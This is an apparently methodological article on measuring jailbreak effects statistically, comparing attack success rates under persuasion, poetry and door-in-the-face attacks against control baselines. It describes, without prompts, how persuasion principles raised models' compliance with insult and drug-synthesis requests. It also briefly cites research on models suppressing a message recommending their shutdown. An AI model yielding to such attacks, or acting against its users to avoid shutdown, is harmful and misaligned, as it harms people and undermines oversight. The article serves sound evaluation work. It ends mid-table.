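# Choosing effect-size measures for comparing attacks on AI models when success rates are near 0% or 100%

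## Attack success rates, controls and the limits at 0% and 100%

A jailbreak is a prompt that aims to make a language model answer a request it should refuse. To measure how well one works, researchers send a model a set of harmful requests with and without the jailbreak and count how many it answers in each case. The share it answers is the attack success rate (ASR). Many published claims about jailbreaks compare these rates to argue that one attack works better than another, or that one model resists attacks better than its rivals. These comparisons can easily mislead when rates are near 0% or 100%, because a rate close to a limit can move very little further in that direction.

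The problem appears in *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether seven principles of persuasion from social psychology would get GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to comply with two requests it often refuses: to insult the user, and to explain how to synthesise a regulated drug. The experiment had 28,000 conversations, 1,000 for each combination of request, principle and condition. One principle, commitment (people try to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to), reached 100.0% compliance on both requests. In the control conversations, which left out the persuasion, the model complied with the insult request 18.8% of the time and the drug request 0.7% of the time. Commitment therefore raised compliance by 81.2 percentage points on the insult request and 99.3 on the drug request.

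The larger gain on the drug request is not evidence that commitment works better there. The two attack rates are equal, so the 18.1-point difference between the gains comes entirely from the controls, which reflect how the model handles each request when nobody is persuading it. The university's summary of the study pools the two requests and gives a jump from 10% to 100%, a gain of 90 points that differs from the gain on either request.

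### What the rate counts

A jailbreak test needs a set of harmful requests, a control condition, an attack condition and a judge. The control condition sends the requests without the attack, or inside a matched neutral prompt. The judge is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes a response and the original request and returns 1 or 0. The attack success rate is the share of cases in the attack condition that the judge scores as 1, and the baseline is the same share in the control condition.

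An attack success rate can be a share of responses or a share of requests. Meincke and colleagues divided by responses, so their 18.8% means 188 compliant answers in 1,000 conversations that all made one request. That is a precise estimate for one wording of one request, but weak evidence about other requests. When they tried three other insults and two other drugs, in 70,000 further conversations, the average gain across all seven principles was 28.4 points, against 38.7 in the main experiment. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) instead divided by the number of requests, which was 50. They counted a request as a success if the judge passed any of the responses an attack was allowed to collect, so extra attempts alone can push the rate up. A rate of 100% in the persuasion study means that the model never refused, whereas in the study of 50 requests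 it can mean that the model gave way at least once on each.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge as much as on the denominator. In the persuasion study, a language model gave each response a yes or a no, and the researchers checked a small sample by hand. Nguyen and colleagues scored one attack with two automated judges. A search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave 2.7%. Judge errors are a particular problem near 0% and 100%, where a few wrong labels can outnumber the real successes or the real failures.

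### Why an attack rate needs a baseline, and which one

Measuring what an attack contributed requires comparing its success rate with the baseline, the success rate without the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier evaluation, for which the published baselines were 31% on the most resistant model they cite and 52% on the least resistant. In some categories the baseline reached 80% to 94%. They read the requests and found many that no reasonable usage policy would forbid. An attack that succeeded 55% of the time on the model with the 52% baseline would have added only three percentage points.

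They compare this to a clinical trial. A 65% three-year survival rate on a new drug means little until one knows that 40% survive on standard care, and it means nothing if the researchers followed the two groups for different lengths of time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, applies the same idea. The researchers send every request plain and then under attack, read the attack rate together with the baseline, and report the percentage-point difference.

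The baseline compliance rate can depend heavily on the choice of control prompt. In the persuasion study, compliance across the seven control prompts ranged from 2.1% to 90.4% for the insult request and from 0.7% to 99.9% for the drug request, even though the model and the requests stayed the same. Meincke and colleagues matched each control prompt to its persuasive version in length, tone and context. This isolates the persuasive element, but it also means the baseline reflects everything else in the prompt. Only the control for commitment was the bare request.

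The measured effect of social proof, the principle that people look to what others do, depends heavily on the choice of control. Social proof raised compliance with the insult request from 90.4% under its matched control to 95.8%, a gain of 5.4 points. Compared with the bare request's 18.8%, the gain is 77.0 points. The smaller figure measures the effect of the single element that differs between two prompts, while the larger one measures the effect of the whole prompt. A study that reports only "gain over control" therefore omits information readers need, namely which control it used.

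### Ceiling and floor

The 100% that commitment reached is a ceiling, and 0% is the corresponding floor. A rate close to either can barely register a further change. These are five of the fourteen results in the persuasion study:

| Principle and request | Control | Attack | Gain in points | Odds, control | Odds, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment, insult | 18.8% | 100.0% | +81.2 | 0.23 | no value |
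| Commitment, drug | 0.7% | 100.0% | +99.3 | 0.007 | no value |
| Liking, drug | 99.9% | 99.6% | −0.3 | 999 | 249 |
| Social proof, insult | 90.4% | 95.8% | +5.4 | 9.4 | 22.8 |
| Liking, insult | 28.3% | 49.6% | +21.3 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The odds are successes divided by failures: 188 successes and 812 failures give 188/812 = 0.23.

Commitment succeeded in all 1,000 trials, which leaves no room to measure a larger effect. A technique with a true success rate of 99.8% would also get a perfect score in about one in seven experiments of this size, so the score cannot distinguish such a technique from a stronger one. Switching to odds does not help, because 1,000 successes divided by zero failures is undefined.

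Liking (people cooperate more with those they like) met the same limit on the drug request. The model complied in 999 of 1,000 control conversations, so liking could add at most one more. The recorded effect is slightly negative, but it rests on three conversations and doesn't show that liking fails on drug requests. On the insult request, liking raised compliance by 21.3 percentage points.

Compression is a milder problem, because a real change is still visible but looks small. On the insult request, social proof cut refusals by more than half, from 96 in 1,000 to 42. Yet the success rate rose by only 5.4 points, a quarter of the gain from liking on the same request. The odds ratios are almost equal, at 2.4 for social proof and 2.5 for liking.

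This doesn't necessarily make the two effects equal, because the counts don't prove that odds are the right scale. Somebody who cares about the number of extra insults should prefer percentage points, which give 54 extra insults per thousand for one effect and 213 for the other. But judging by the odds, that fourfold gap could come from the difference in starting rates alone.

Limits like these can affect much of an experiment. Meincke and colleagues repeated their design on the larger GPT-4o, with 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of them the control was already at 100%, and in another 10 both the control and the attack stayed at 0%. They excluded those 22 and reported a rise from 23% to 33% in the other 27. Including the 22 would have cut the average gain from 10.4 points to 5.7 at most, since none of them shows an increase. They also defined a ceiling by the control alone,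 so a case such as commitment on GPT-4o mini, where only the attack condition saturates, would stay in the average.

### Three comparisons that use the same rates

The persuasion study compares the success rates of an attack and a control on one model, so its result depends on the baseline. The main risk is that one of the two rates is 0% or 100%.

Two attacks share a baseline if they run on the same model with the same requests, judge and control. The attack with the higher success rate then has the larger effect whether it is measured in percentage points, ratios or odds, and only the size of the gap between the attacks depends on the measure. The seven persuasion principles don't share a baseline because each has its own control, and Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking them.

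Attacks that tie at 0% or 100% are still hard to compare, even with a shared baseline. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models and also reported results for the plain requests. On Llama 2, with the stricter language-model judge, three of the eight attacks scored 0%, and so did the plain requests. Fifty requests are too few to show whether those attacks are equally useless or one of them comes much closer to succeeding than the others. On a second model, Vicuna, two attacks tied at 100% when the judge only searched for refusal phrases. Their responses differed greatly in content, however, and the stricter judge gave the two attacks 6% and 64%.

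The limits at 0% and 100% most affect comparisons of one attack across several models, because the models almost never have the same baseline success rate. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models with the same procedure, using 400 requests per condition, and baselines ranged from 1.8% to 16.8%. Success rates rose from 11.8% to 70.8% on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 1.8% to 9.4% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. The gains were 59.0 and 7.6 percentage points, a ratio of nearly eight to one. The attack multiplied the odds of success by about 18 on the first model and about 6 on the second, a ratio closer to three to one. Pal attributes most of the spread in percentage points to the small models' higher baselines. The models differ on both scales, but how much more vulnerable the small model looks depends heavily on the scale chosen.

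### Where false patterns come from

Three conditions account for most of the misleading patterns in such comparisons: saturation, small control samples and unequal baselines.

Saturation, meaning a rate at or very near a limit, can produce an apparent difference, as with commitment's 81 and 99 points, or hide a real one, as with the two attacks tied at 100% on Vicuna. Researchers can avoid it by pretesting requests. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the GPT-4o mini study, used a pilot to select six target substances for which models neither always refused nor always complied. Across 126,000 conversations with three newer models, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. This 16-point increase applies to requests from the middle of the scale. It is little evidence of how persuasion affects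 requests that models refuse every time, which are presumably the ones a safety team worries about most.

When the baseline is low, a small control sample makes the ratio of attack rate to baseline much less reliable than the difference between them. The MLCommons benchmark uses only 24 plain requests for each of its eleven categories of harm and sends them to eight models, which gives 192 control responses per category. For violent crimes, Maple and colleagues report a baseline of 1.56%, or 3 unsafe responses out of 192, and an attack rate of 16.67%, about eleven times the baseline. One more unsafe control response would have reduced that ratio to eight, and one fewer would have raised it to sixteen. Either change would have moved the difference between the two rates by only about half a percentage point.

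In the same benchmark, attack success rates vary little across categories, with all eleven between 14.78% and 22.66%. The gap between attack and control therefore tends to be smaller where the baseline is higher, as it was for commitment. Violent crimes show the largest gap, at 15.11 points. Sexual content has the highest baseline, at 20.31%, and a gap of −2.64 points, as if the attacks had made the models safer.

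Maple and colleagues offer two explanations. Categories that models refuse most reliably have the most refusal for an attack to undo, and categories with high baselines have "less room to move". The first is plausible, but the second cannot explain much here, since a baseline of 20.31% still leaves almost 80 points above it. Chance probably contributes too, because any error in the baseline changes the gap by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the 24 plain requests in a category happened to draw unusually few unsafe responses, the baseline would be lower and the gap wider.

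## Computing the measures from the same counts

Every measure of an attack's effect starts from four counts: the successes and failures under attack, and the successes and failures in the control condition. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, provides a clean set. The experiment tested whether a model becomes more likely to grant a small request if it has just refused a larger version of it. Nine models answered 60 small requests, ten times each with nothing before them (the control) and ten times each after the larger request (the attack). Two judge models scored every response, and a response counted as a success only when both labelled it as compliance. These are the counts for Opus 5, an Anthropic model, worked back from the published percentages:

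| | Successes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | a = 395 | b = 205 | n₁ = 600 |
| Control | c = 176 | d = 424 | n₀ = 600 |

The attack success rate, p₁, is 395/600, or 65.8%. The baseline, p₀, is 176/600, or 29.3%. Here, "refusal" means any failure, including partial answers and requests for clarification.

### Formulas

| Measure | Formula | Overall range | Range at baseline p₀ | Standard error |
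|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | p₁ − p₀ | −1 to 1 | −p₀ to 1 − p₀ | √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀] |
| Relative risk of compliance | p₁/p₀ | 0 to ∞ | 0 to 1/p₀ | √[1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀], for the logarithm |
| Relative risk of refusal | (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) | 0 to ∞ | 0 to 1/(1 − p₀) | √[1/b − 1/n₁ + 1/d − 1/n₀], for the logarithm |
| Odds ratio | ad/bc | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | √[1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d], for the logarithm |
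| Log-odds shift | ln(ad/bc) | −∞ to ∞ | −∞ to ∞ | √[1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d] |

A rate p measured on n independent responses has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n], and the other standard errors follow from this one. Dividing it by p gives the standard error of the log rate, and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives that of the log-odds. The standard error of a comparison is the square root of the sum of the two conditions' squared standard errors. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For ratios, the interval must be calculated on the logarithmic scale and its end points then converted back.

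For Opus 5 the results are:

| Measure | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 36.5 points | 2.7 points | 31.2 to 41.8 |
| Relative risk of compliance | 2.24 | 0.070 (log) | 1.96 to 2.57 |
| Relative risk of refusal | 0.48 | 0.062 (log) | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Odds ratio | 4.64 | 0.124 (log) | 3.64 to 5.92 |
| Log-odds shift | 1.54 | 0.124 | 1.29 to 1.78 |

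These intervals are too narrow because the 600 conversations in each condition are not independent. They are ten repeats of 60 requests, and the attack works much better on some requests than on others. Jordan resampled whole requests instead of single conversations and got an interval of 28.2 to 45.0 points, which is 1.6 times as wide. The textbook formulas are safe only when each response comes from a different request, or when the claim is only about those particular requests.

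The measures always agree on the direction of a single attack's effect relative to a single control. If the point difference is above zero, the relative risk of compliance and the odds ratio are above 1 and the relative risk of refusal is below 1. The measures can disagree about which of two effects is larger.

The odds ratio equals the relative risk of compliance divided by the relative risk of refusal. When an attack works, the relative risk of compliance is above 1 and that of refusal is below 1, so the odds ratio is further from 1 than either. How much further depends on how common success is. *Estimating Risk Ratios and Risk Differences*, a 2020 guide by Holmberg and Andersen for the medical journal JAMA, gives the example of an outcome that rises from 1% to 2%. The relative risk is 2.00 and the odds ratio is 2.02, because the share without the outcome has hardly changed. When an outcome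 rises from 40% to 50%, the relative risk is 1.25 and the odds ratio is 1.50. Reading that odds ratio as "50% more likely" doubles the actual relative increase of 25%.

This kind of mistake also appears in press coverage of jailbreak research. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes the rise in compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% in the 2026 persuasion study as enough to "more than double the odds". The odds rose from 0.546 to 1.053, a ratio of 1.93, so they slightly less than doubled. Most readers will also take "odds" to mean chances, and compliance became only 1.45 times as common.

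### How the measures behave near the limits

Because the success rate under attack, p₁, cannot exceed 1, the point difference is at most 1 − p₀ and the relative risk is at most 1/p₀. The odds ratio has no maximum, because the odds of success under attack grow without limit as p₁ approaches 1.

The cap on relative risk falls quickly as the baseline rises. In Jordan's experiment, Opus 4.8 went from 3.7% to 17.3%, a relative risk of 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol granted 58.8% of the small requests in the control condition, so its relative risk could not exceed 1.70 even if it complied every time.

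The cap on the point difference is less severe at low baselines. Opus 5's attack success rate could rise by at most 70.7 points from its baseline, and the attack raised it by 36.5 points, or 52% of that maximum. Refusals also fell by 52%. These two percentages are always equal, because (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀) is 1 minus the relative risk of refusal. A paper that reports the "share of the remaining gap closed" is therefore reporting the proportional fall in refusals.

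When an attack backfires, successes can fall only to zero and refusals can rise only to 100%. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, successes fell from 148 in 600 to 10, a drop of 23.0 percentage points out of a possible 24.7, with an odds ratio of 0.05. Refusals rose by only 31%, out of a possible 33%, because they were already common. On GPT-5.6 sol, compliance fell from 58.8% to 43.3% and refusals rose by 38%. Measured by the relative increase in refusals, the attack backfired more on GPT-5.6 sol than on Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though compliance almost vanished on Gemini.

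Precision also changes near the limits, and differently for each measure. The following figures are the standard errors of a single rate measured on 600 independent responses:

| True rate | In points | Log of success rate | Log of refusal rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.406 | 0.004 | 0.410 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.136 |
| 50% | 2.04 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.082 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.136 |
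| 99% | 0.41 | 0.004 | 0.406 | 0.410 |

An estimated success rate is most precise near 0% and 100% when measured in percentage points, but least precise there when measured in log-odds. At a true rate of 1% or 99%, an error of one standard error multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. The relative risk of compliance is imprecise only when success rates are near 0%, and the relative risk of refusal only when they are near 100%.

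Jordan's results for Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, show how unstable relative risk becomes when the baseline is very low. Jordan also ran a second control, in which the model first answered a harmless question on the same topic. Haiku 4.5 granted the small request 29.8% of the time with nothing before it, 0.3% of the time after the harmless question and 13.8% of the time under attack. The attack therefore lowered compliance by 16.0 points compared with the bare request (relative risk 0.46), but raised it by 13.5 points compared with the second control (relative risk 41.5). The direction changes because the control is different, but the second ratio is so large because its denominator is only two successes in 600. With one success instead of two, the relative risk would have been 83, while the point difference would have changed by less than 0.2.

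When success rates are near 0% or 100%, the small standard error of a percentage-point difference can mislead. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent seven open-weight models 50 prompts from each of five attack families and computed confidence intervals from the spread of the 0 and 1 labels. Four of the models complied with none of the 50 direct requests. Labels that are all 0 have no spread, so this method would give each of those four results an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 50 refusals don't prove that a model never complies. For the relative risk and the odds ratio, a zero count in some cells instead leaves the measure or its standard error undefined, but both problems have standard corrections.

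### Counting refusals instead of successes

A researcher can describe the same experiment by its successes or by its refusals. The choice changes only the sign of the point difference, so 36.5 points more compliance is 36.5 points less refusal. Swapping success and refusal changes the odds ratio from ad/bc to its reciprocal, bc/ad. On Opus 5, the odds of compliance rose by a factor of 4.64, and the odds of refusal fell by the same factor. The log-odds shift changes from +1.54 to −1.54, with the same standard error.

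Relative risk lacks this symmetry. On Opus 5, compliance became 2.24 times as common, while refusals fell to 0.48 of their former level, a 2.07-fold reduction. Calculating either ratio from the other requires the baseline rate.

Two of Holmberg and Andersen's examples are a rise from 40% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 60%. These are mirror images, because the second is a fall from 50% to 40% in the opposite outcome. Both have an odds ratio of 1.50 and a difference of 10 points. The relative risks of success are 1.25 and 1.20, which makes the first rise look larger. But failures fall by 17% in the first case and 20% in the second, so the second change looks larger to anyone counting failures.

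The same reversal appears in Niloy and Rahaman's tests of defences. When they added a system prompt reminding the model to refuse harmful requests, Mistral-7B's attack success rate fell from 50% to 10%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 45% to 5%. They report a reduction of 40 percentage points on each. Successful attacks fell by 80% on Mistral and 89% on Llama, so the defence seems to work better on Llama. Refusals rose by 80% on Mistral and 73% on Llama, which favours Mistral. The odds of a successful attack fell by a factor of 9 on Mistral and 15.5 on Llama, so the odds ratio favours Llama. However, each model was tested on only 20 prompts, and with the defence in place two attacks succeeded on Mistral and one on Llama, a difference of a single response.

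### Ranking the seven persuasion principles

The 2026 persuasion study is a larger example. For each principle, Meincke and colleagues ran 9,000 conversations with the persuasive prompt and 9,000 with its matched control. Besides commitment, social proof and liking, the principles were unity (a sense of shared identity), authority (deference to experts), scarcity (limited time or supply) and reciprocity (returning favours).

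The published rates may not be simple proportions. The judge scored each response as no compliance, partial compliance or full compliance, but the study's own summary gives one rate per condition without explaining how it combined the three levels. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, writes that the models complied "in some capacity" in 35.3% of control conversations, which suggests that partial compliance counted as a success. If it counted as half a success instead, the rate would be an average score, and dividing it by one minus the rate would not give real odds. The odds ratios and relative risks below are therefore illustrative and assume that each published rate is a share of conversations.

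How partial answers are counted can matter a great deal. Niloy and Rahaman's judge also used a partial category, and for attacks that disguised the text of the request, they report a success rate of 62.3% (odds of 1.65) with partial answers included and 7.1% (odds of 0.08) without them.

| Principle | Control | Attack | Points | Relative risk, compliance | Relative risk, refusal | Odds ratio | Log-odds shift |
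|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | +36 | 1.77 | 0.32 | 5.51 | 1.71 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | +22 | 1.96 | 0.71 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | +19 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | +10 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 0.48 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | +9 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 1.45 | 0.37 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | +7 | 1.29 | 0.91 | 1.42 | 0.35 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | +7 | 1.37 | 0.91 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

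Commitment has the largest effect in percentage points and by the odds ratio, and it also cuts refusals the most. Unity has the largest relative risk of compliance, at 1.96. Much of this difference in ranking arises because relative risk cannot exceed 1 divided by the control rate. Commitment's control rate was 47%, so its relative risk could not exceed 2.13, and it would have needed a compliance rate of 92% under attack to match unity. Unity's control rate was 23%, which allows a relative risk of up to 4.35.

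Second place also depends on the measure. Unity is ahead of social proof in percentage points, relative risk of compliance and odds, but social proof cut refusals by 44% and unity by only 29%. Scarcity has the smallest relative risk of compliance of all seven principles, yet it cut refusals more than authority, reciprocity or liking did. Liking and reciprocity had the smallest effects in percentage points and on refusals, as Meincke and colleagues write, but liking ranks fourth by relative risk of compliance, ahead of social proof.

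These reversals are easy to check for because, when two attacks both raise compliance, every measure in the table ranks them the same way if the two relative risks do. The point difference equals p₀ × (relative risk of compliance − 1), and also (1 − p₀) × (proportional fall in refusals). If one attack is stronger on both relative risks, its point difference must be larger, by the first expression if its baseline is higher and by the second if its baseline is lower. Its odds ratio must also be larger, because the odds ratio is the relative risk of compliance divided by the relative risk of refusal. Of the 21 possible pairs of principles, the two relative risks give the same ranking for 13 and opposite rankings for 8.

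The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so some of the eight failures might not hold for the unrounded rates. Liking and reciprocity are so close that rounding alone could reverse their order. The reversals at the top hold despite the rounding, because unity's relative risk of compliance was at least 1.89 and commitment's at most 1.80, and social proof still cut refusals more than unity.

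Meincke and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the principles by persuasiveness in general, because the effects varied substantially with how each prompt expressed its principle. The effects also differed greatly between models and substances, which the averages don't show. Knowledge at Wharton reports that unity raised Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one steroid, a relative risk of 11 and an odds ratio of about 30. Across all models and substances, unity has a relative risk of 1.96 and an odds ratio of 2.74. A relative risk of 11 is impossible at the average control rate of 23%, because it would require a compliance rate above 100%.

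The change of order does not depend on the three-level scoring, because it also occurs with Jordan's strictly binary outcome. Opus 5 gained more percentage points than Opus 4.5, 36.5 against 25.8. But Opus 4.5 started from only 6.5% and rose to 32.3%, so it has the higher relative risk of compliance (4.97 against 2.24) and the higher odds ratio (6.87 against 4.64). The published intervals for the two point differences overlap, so even Opus 5's lead in percentage points is uncertain.

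Medical researchers face a related problem in network meta-analysis, which combines many trials to compare several treatments at once. Chiocchia, White and Salanti (2022), in *The complexity underlying treatment rankings*, warn that a treatment's place can change depending on whether treatments are ranked by, for example, average rank, average effect or probability of being the best. This can happen when some treatments have far more data than others. Because each statistic defines the "preferable treatment" differently, they don't treat any single ranking as the right one, and they advise researchers to state in advance which question they want to answer with the ranking.

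*How to Conduct a Bayesian Network Meta-Analysis* compares five treatments, A to E, in a worked example where C and D have similar effects and their order depends on the measure. Relative to A, the average log-odds shift is −1.93 for D and −1.89 for C, so D is slightly further from A. The average odds ratios, 0.196 for D and 0.157 for C, reverse this order because the estimate for D is much less certain, and averaging odds ratios gives extra weight to the high values in its wide range. The relative risks, 0.42 for D and 0.41 for C, also put C further from A.

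The medical example assumes the same baseline risk for every treatment, so the choice between odds ratio and relative risk cannot by itself reorder the underlying effects. In the persuasion results, however, control rates ranged from 19% to 57%, so that choice can change the order of the principles even when every rate is known exactly.

### Cohen's d and Cohen's h

Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was designed for measurements such as test scores, but software will also compute it from labels of 0 and 1. Niloy and Rahaman name it as the effect size for their comparisons between models, which use one such label per prompt. For two groups of equal size the formula becomes:

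d = (p₁ − p₀) / √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/2}

The denominator of d is a standard deviation. For a 0-or-1 label, unlike a test score, the success rate p fixes the standard deviation at √[p(1 − p)]. This is 0.50 at a rate of 50% and 0.10 at a rate of 1%, so the same gap in points gives a larger d near 0% or 100%. Niloy and Rahaman found that attacks trying to cancel the model's safety instructions succeeded 8% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 0% on Phi-4-14B. Disguised requests succeeded 64% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 56% on Gemma2-9B. Both gaps are 8 points, but d is 0.42 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

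Cohen's d becomes almost meaningless when success rates are near 0% or 100%. In the 2025 persuasion study, the commitment technique raised the success rate to 100% on both the insult request (from 18.8%) and the drug request (from 0.7%), but d is 2.9 for the insult request and 16.8 for the drug request. The drug figure is so large because nearly all the labels within each group are the same, so the pooled standard deviation that d divides by is close to zero.

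Cohen's h avoids this denominator. It transforms each rate before subtracting, with angles in radians:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₀)

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100% so that the standard error of h is about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) whatever the rates, although this approximation is less accurate when a group has very few successes or failures. With 50 prompts per model, the standard error is 0.20. The two 8-point gaps give h values of 0.57 and 0.16, or about 2.9 and 0.8 standard errors. Equal values of h are about equally easy to detect with the same number of responses, which makes h useful for planning sample sizes.

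The measures h and d barely differ when success rates are in the middle of the range. On the 2026 persuasion rates, commitment has a d of 0.82 and an h of 0.78, and for the other six principles the two measures differ by at most 0.01. Swapping success and refusal changes only the sign of h, and h is defined even when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%.

Cohen's h still depends on the baseline and still has a maximum, which is π − 2 arcsin(√p₀) for a control rate of p₀. For commitment in the 2025 study, h is 2.24 on the insult request and 2.97 on the drug request. Both values are the maximum for their baselines, and the gains in percentage points were also the maximum.

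## Choosing the measure that answers the question

The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison, because different measures can rank the same attacks differently. A defender can use the percentage-point difference, given with the baseline, to estimate how many more harmful answers to expect. Relative risk describes how many times more likely an attack makes a rare event. The log-odds shift is the usual candidate for comparing models' susceptibility to attack when their baselines are far apart, but it works only if an attack's shift stays the same as the baseline changes. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about which measure, if any, meets that condition.

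### Extra harmful answers

If an attack raises compliance from 8% to 43%, 10,000 attacked requests produce 3,500 more harmful answers than the same requests would without the attack. That is about three requests per extra harmful answer, a ratio doctors call the number needed to treat.

A choice between two policies also depends on the percentage-point difference. *Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* describes a result by the philosophers Sprenger and Stegenga that a costlier treatment is worth choosing exactly when its gain in recovery rate exceeds its extra cost divided by the value of a recovery. Suppose the harm from one harmful answer is 500 times the cost of filtering a request. The filter is then worth using if it prevents more than 2 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. The relative risk is not enough to make this decision, because a doubling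 can mean a rise of a thousandth of a percentage point or of 50 points.

This reasoning assumes that the measured difference applies to the case at hand, but it often doesn't. For example, an attack can't add 60 percentage points to the compliance rate of a model that already complies half the time. The same paper therefore argues that a relative measure can be better for a new setting, where the decision-maker applies it to the local baseline and calculates the difference. Choosing which relative measure to use is harder.

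### Relative risk and the "18 times" headline

Relative risk suits someone who already knows how often a rare event happens and wants to know by what factor an attack multiplies it. It is a poor summary of many models with different baselines, as a study of poetry shows. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, sent 25 models 1,200 harmful requests in prose and again in verse, and three judge models voted on each response. The abstract reports success rates "up to 18 times higher" than in prose. These are some of the results behind it:

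| Model | Prose | Verse | Points | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-max | 2.93% | 55.44% | +52.5 | 18.9 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-chat-v3.1 | 8.81% | 76.71% | +67.9 | 8.7 | 34.1 |
| Magistral-medium | 22.92% | 77.19% | +54.3 | 3.4 | 11.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82% | 8.94% | +8.1 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% | −1.7 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% | +35.0 | 5.3 | 8.6 |

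The headline figure comes from one model, Qwen3-max. The next-highest relative risk is 10.9, the median is 5.6, and the relative risk calculated from the overall rates is 5.3. Qwen3-max ranks only tenth by percentage-point increase. Magistral-medium had a slightly larger increase, but its baseline was so high that even a 100% success rate would have given a relative risk of only about 4.4. "From 8% to 43% on average" is a better headline because it gives both rates and describes the typical result.

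The ratios elsewhere in the paper are less reliable. The introduction gives the increase in compliance as "up to three times", although 19 of the 25 models exceed that. The conclusion states that a change of style can cut refusal rates by an order of magnitude. Some compliance rates did rise tenfold, but the largest fall in refusals on these 1,200 requests was by a factor of 3.9, from 91.2% to 23.3% on DeepSeek-chat-v3.1.

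### Grades that divide by a reference system

MLCommons uses relative risk to grade systems on its benchmarks. The scheme in *AILuminate* (2025), which introduced the consortium's safety benchmark, divides a system's rate of harmful answers by that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded Very Good, between 0.5 and 1.5 Good, from 1.5 up to 3 Fair, and 3 or more Poor. Excellent instead requires an absolute rate of at most 0.1%.

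This ratio has the same ceiling as relative risk. If the reference system gives harmful answers more than a third of the time, no system can give them three times as often, so none can be graded Poor. If the reference rate is above two thirds, none can be graded Fair either, and even a system that complied with every request would be graded Good.

| Reference rate | Very Good, up to | Good, below | Fair, below | Poor, from |
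|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 15% |
| 15.4% | 7.7% | 23.1% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| 40% | 20% | 60% | no upper limit | unreachable |
| 70% | 35% | no upper limit | unreachable | unreachable |

Attacks could easily push a reference rate that high. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 text systems with the first version of the jailbreak benchmark. Attacks raised the average rate of harmful answers from 20.1% to 39.9%. If they had divided each system's rate under attack by a reference rate of 39.9%, also measured under attack, Poor would have begun at 120%.

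The published grades avoid this by keeping the reference rate fixed, so all five grades remain reachable. MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, uses the same cut-offs (7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%) for the plain and attacked conditions, which implies a constant reference rate of about 15.4%. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues choose the reference system by its performance without attacks and apply it "identically" to both conditions, which appears to fix the rate in the same way.

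With a fixed denominator, though, the grades are bands of absolute rates, and the bands are so unequal that the number of grades lost is a bad measure of an attack's effect. A system that goes from 7% to 24% under attack drops two grades, from Very Good to Fair. One that goes from 24% to 46% stays at Fair, despite a larger rise in percentage points, and one that goes from 50% to 100% stays at Poor.

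### The argument for odds

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has argued for odds ratios. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied what makes models act against their users' wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommends shutting the model down. They varied 12 features of the situation across 11 test environments and 23 models. A change from 1% to 5% and a change from 50% to 54% are both four points, they write, but the first is a much more significant relative change. The odds ratios are 5.2 and 1.2. They also list four changes that a good measure should in their view treat as about equal:

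| Change | Odds ratio | Relative risk | Extra events per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2.02 | 2.00 | 100 |
| 5% to 10% | 2.11 | 2.00 | 500 |
| 33% to 50% | 2.03 | 1.52 | 1,700 |
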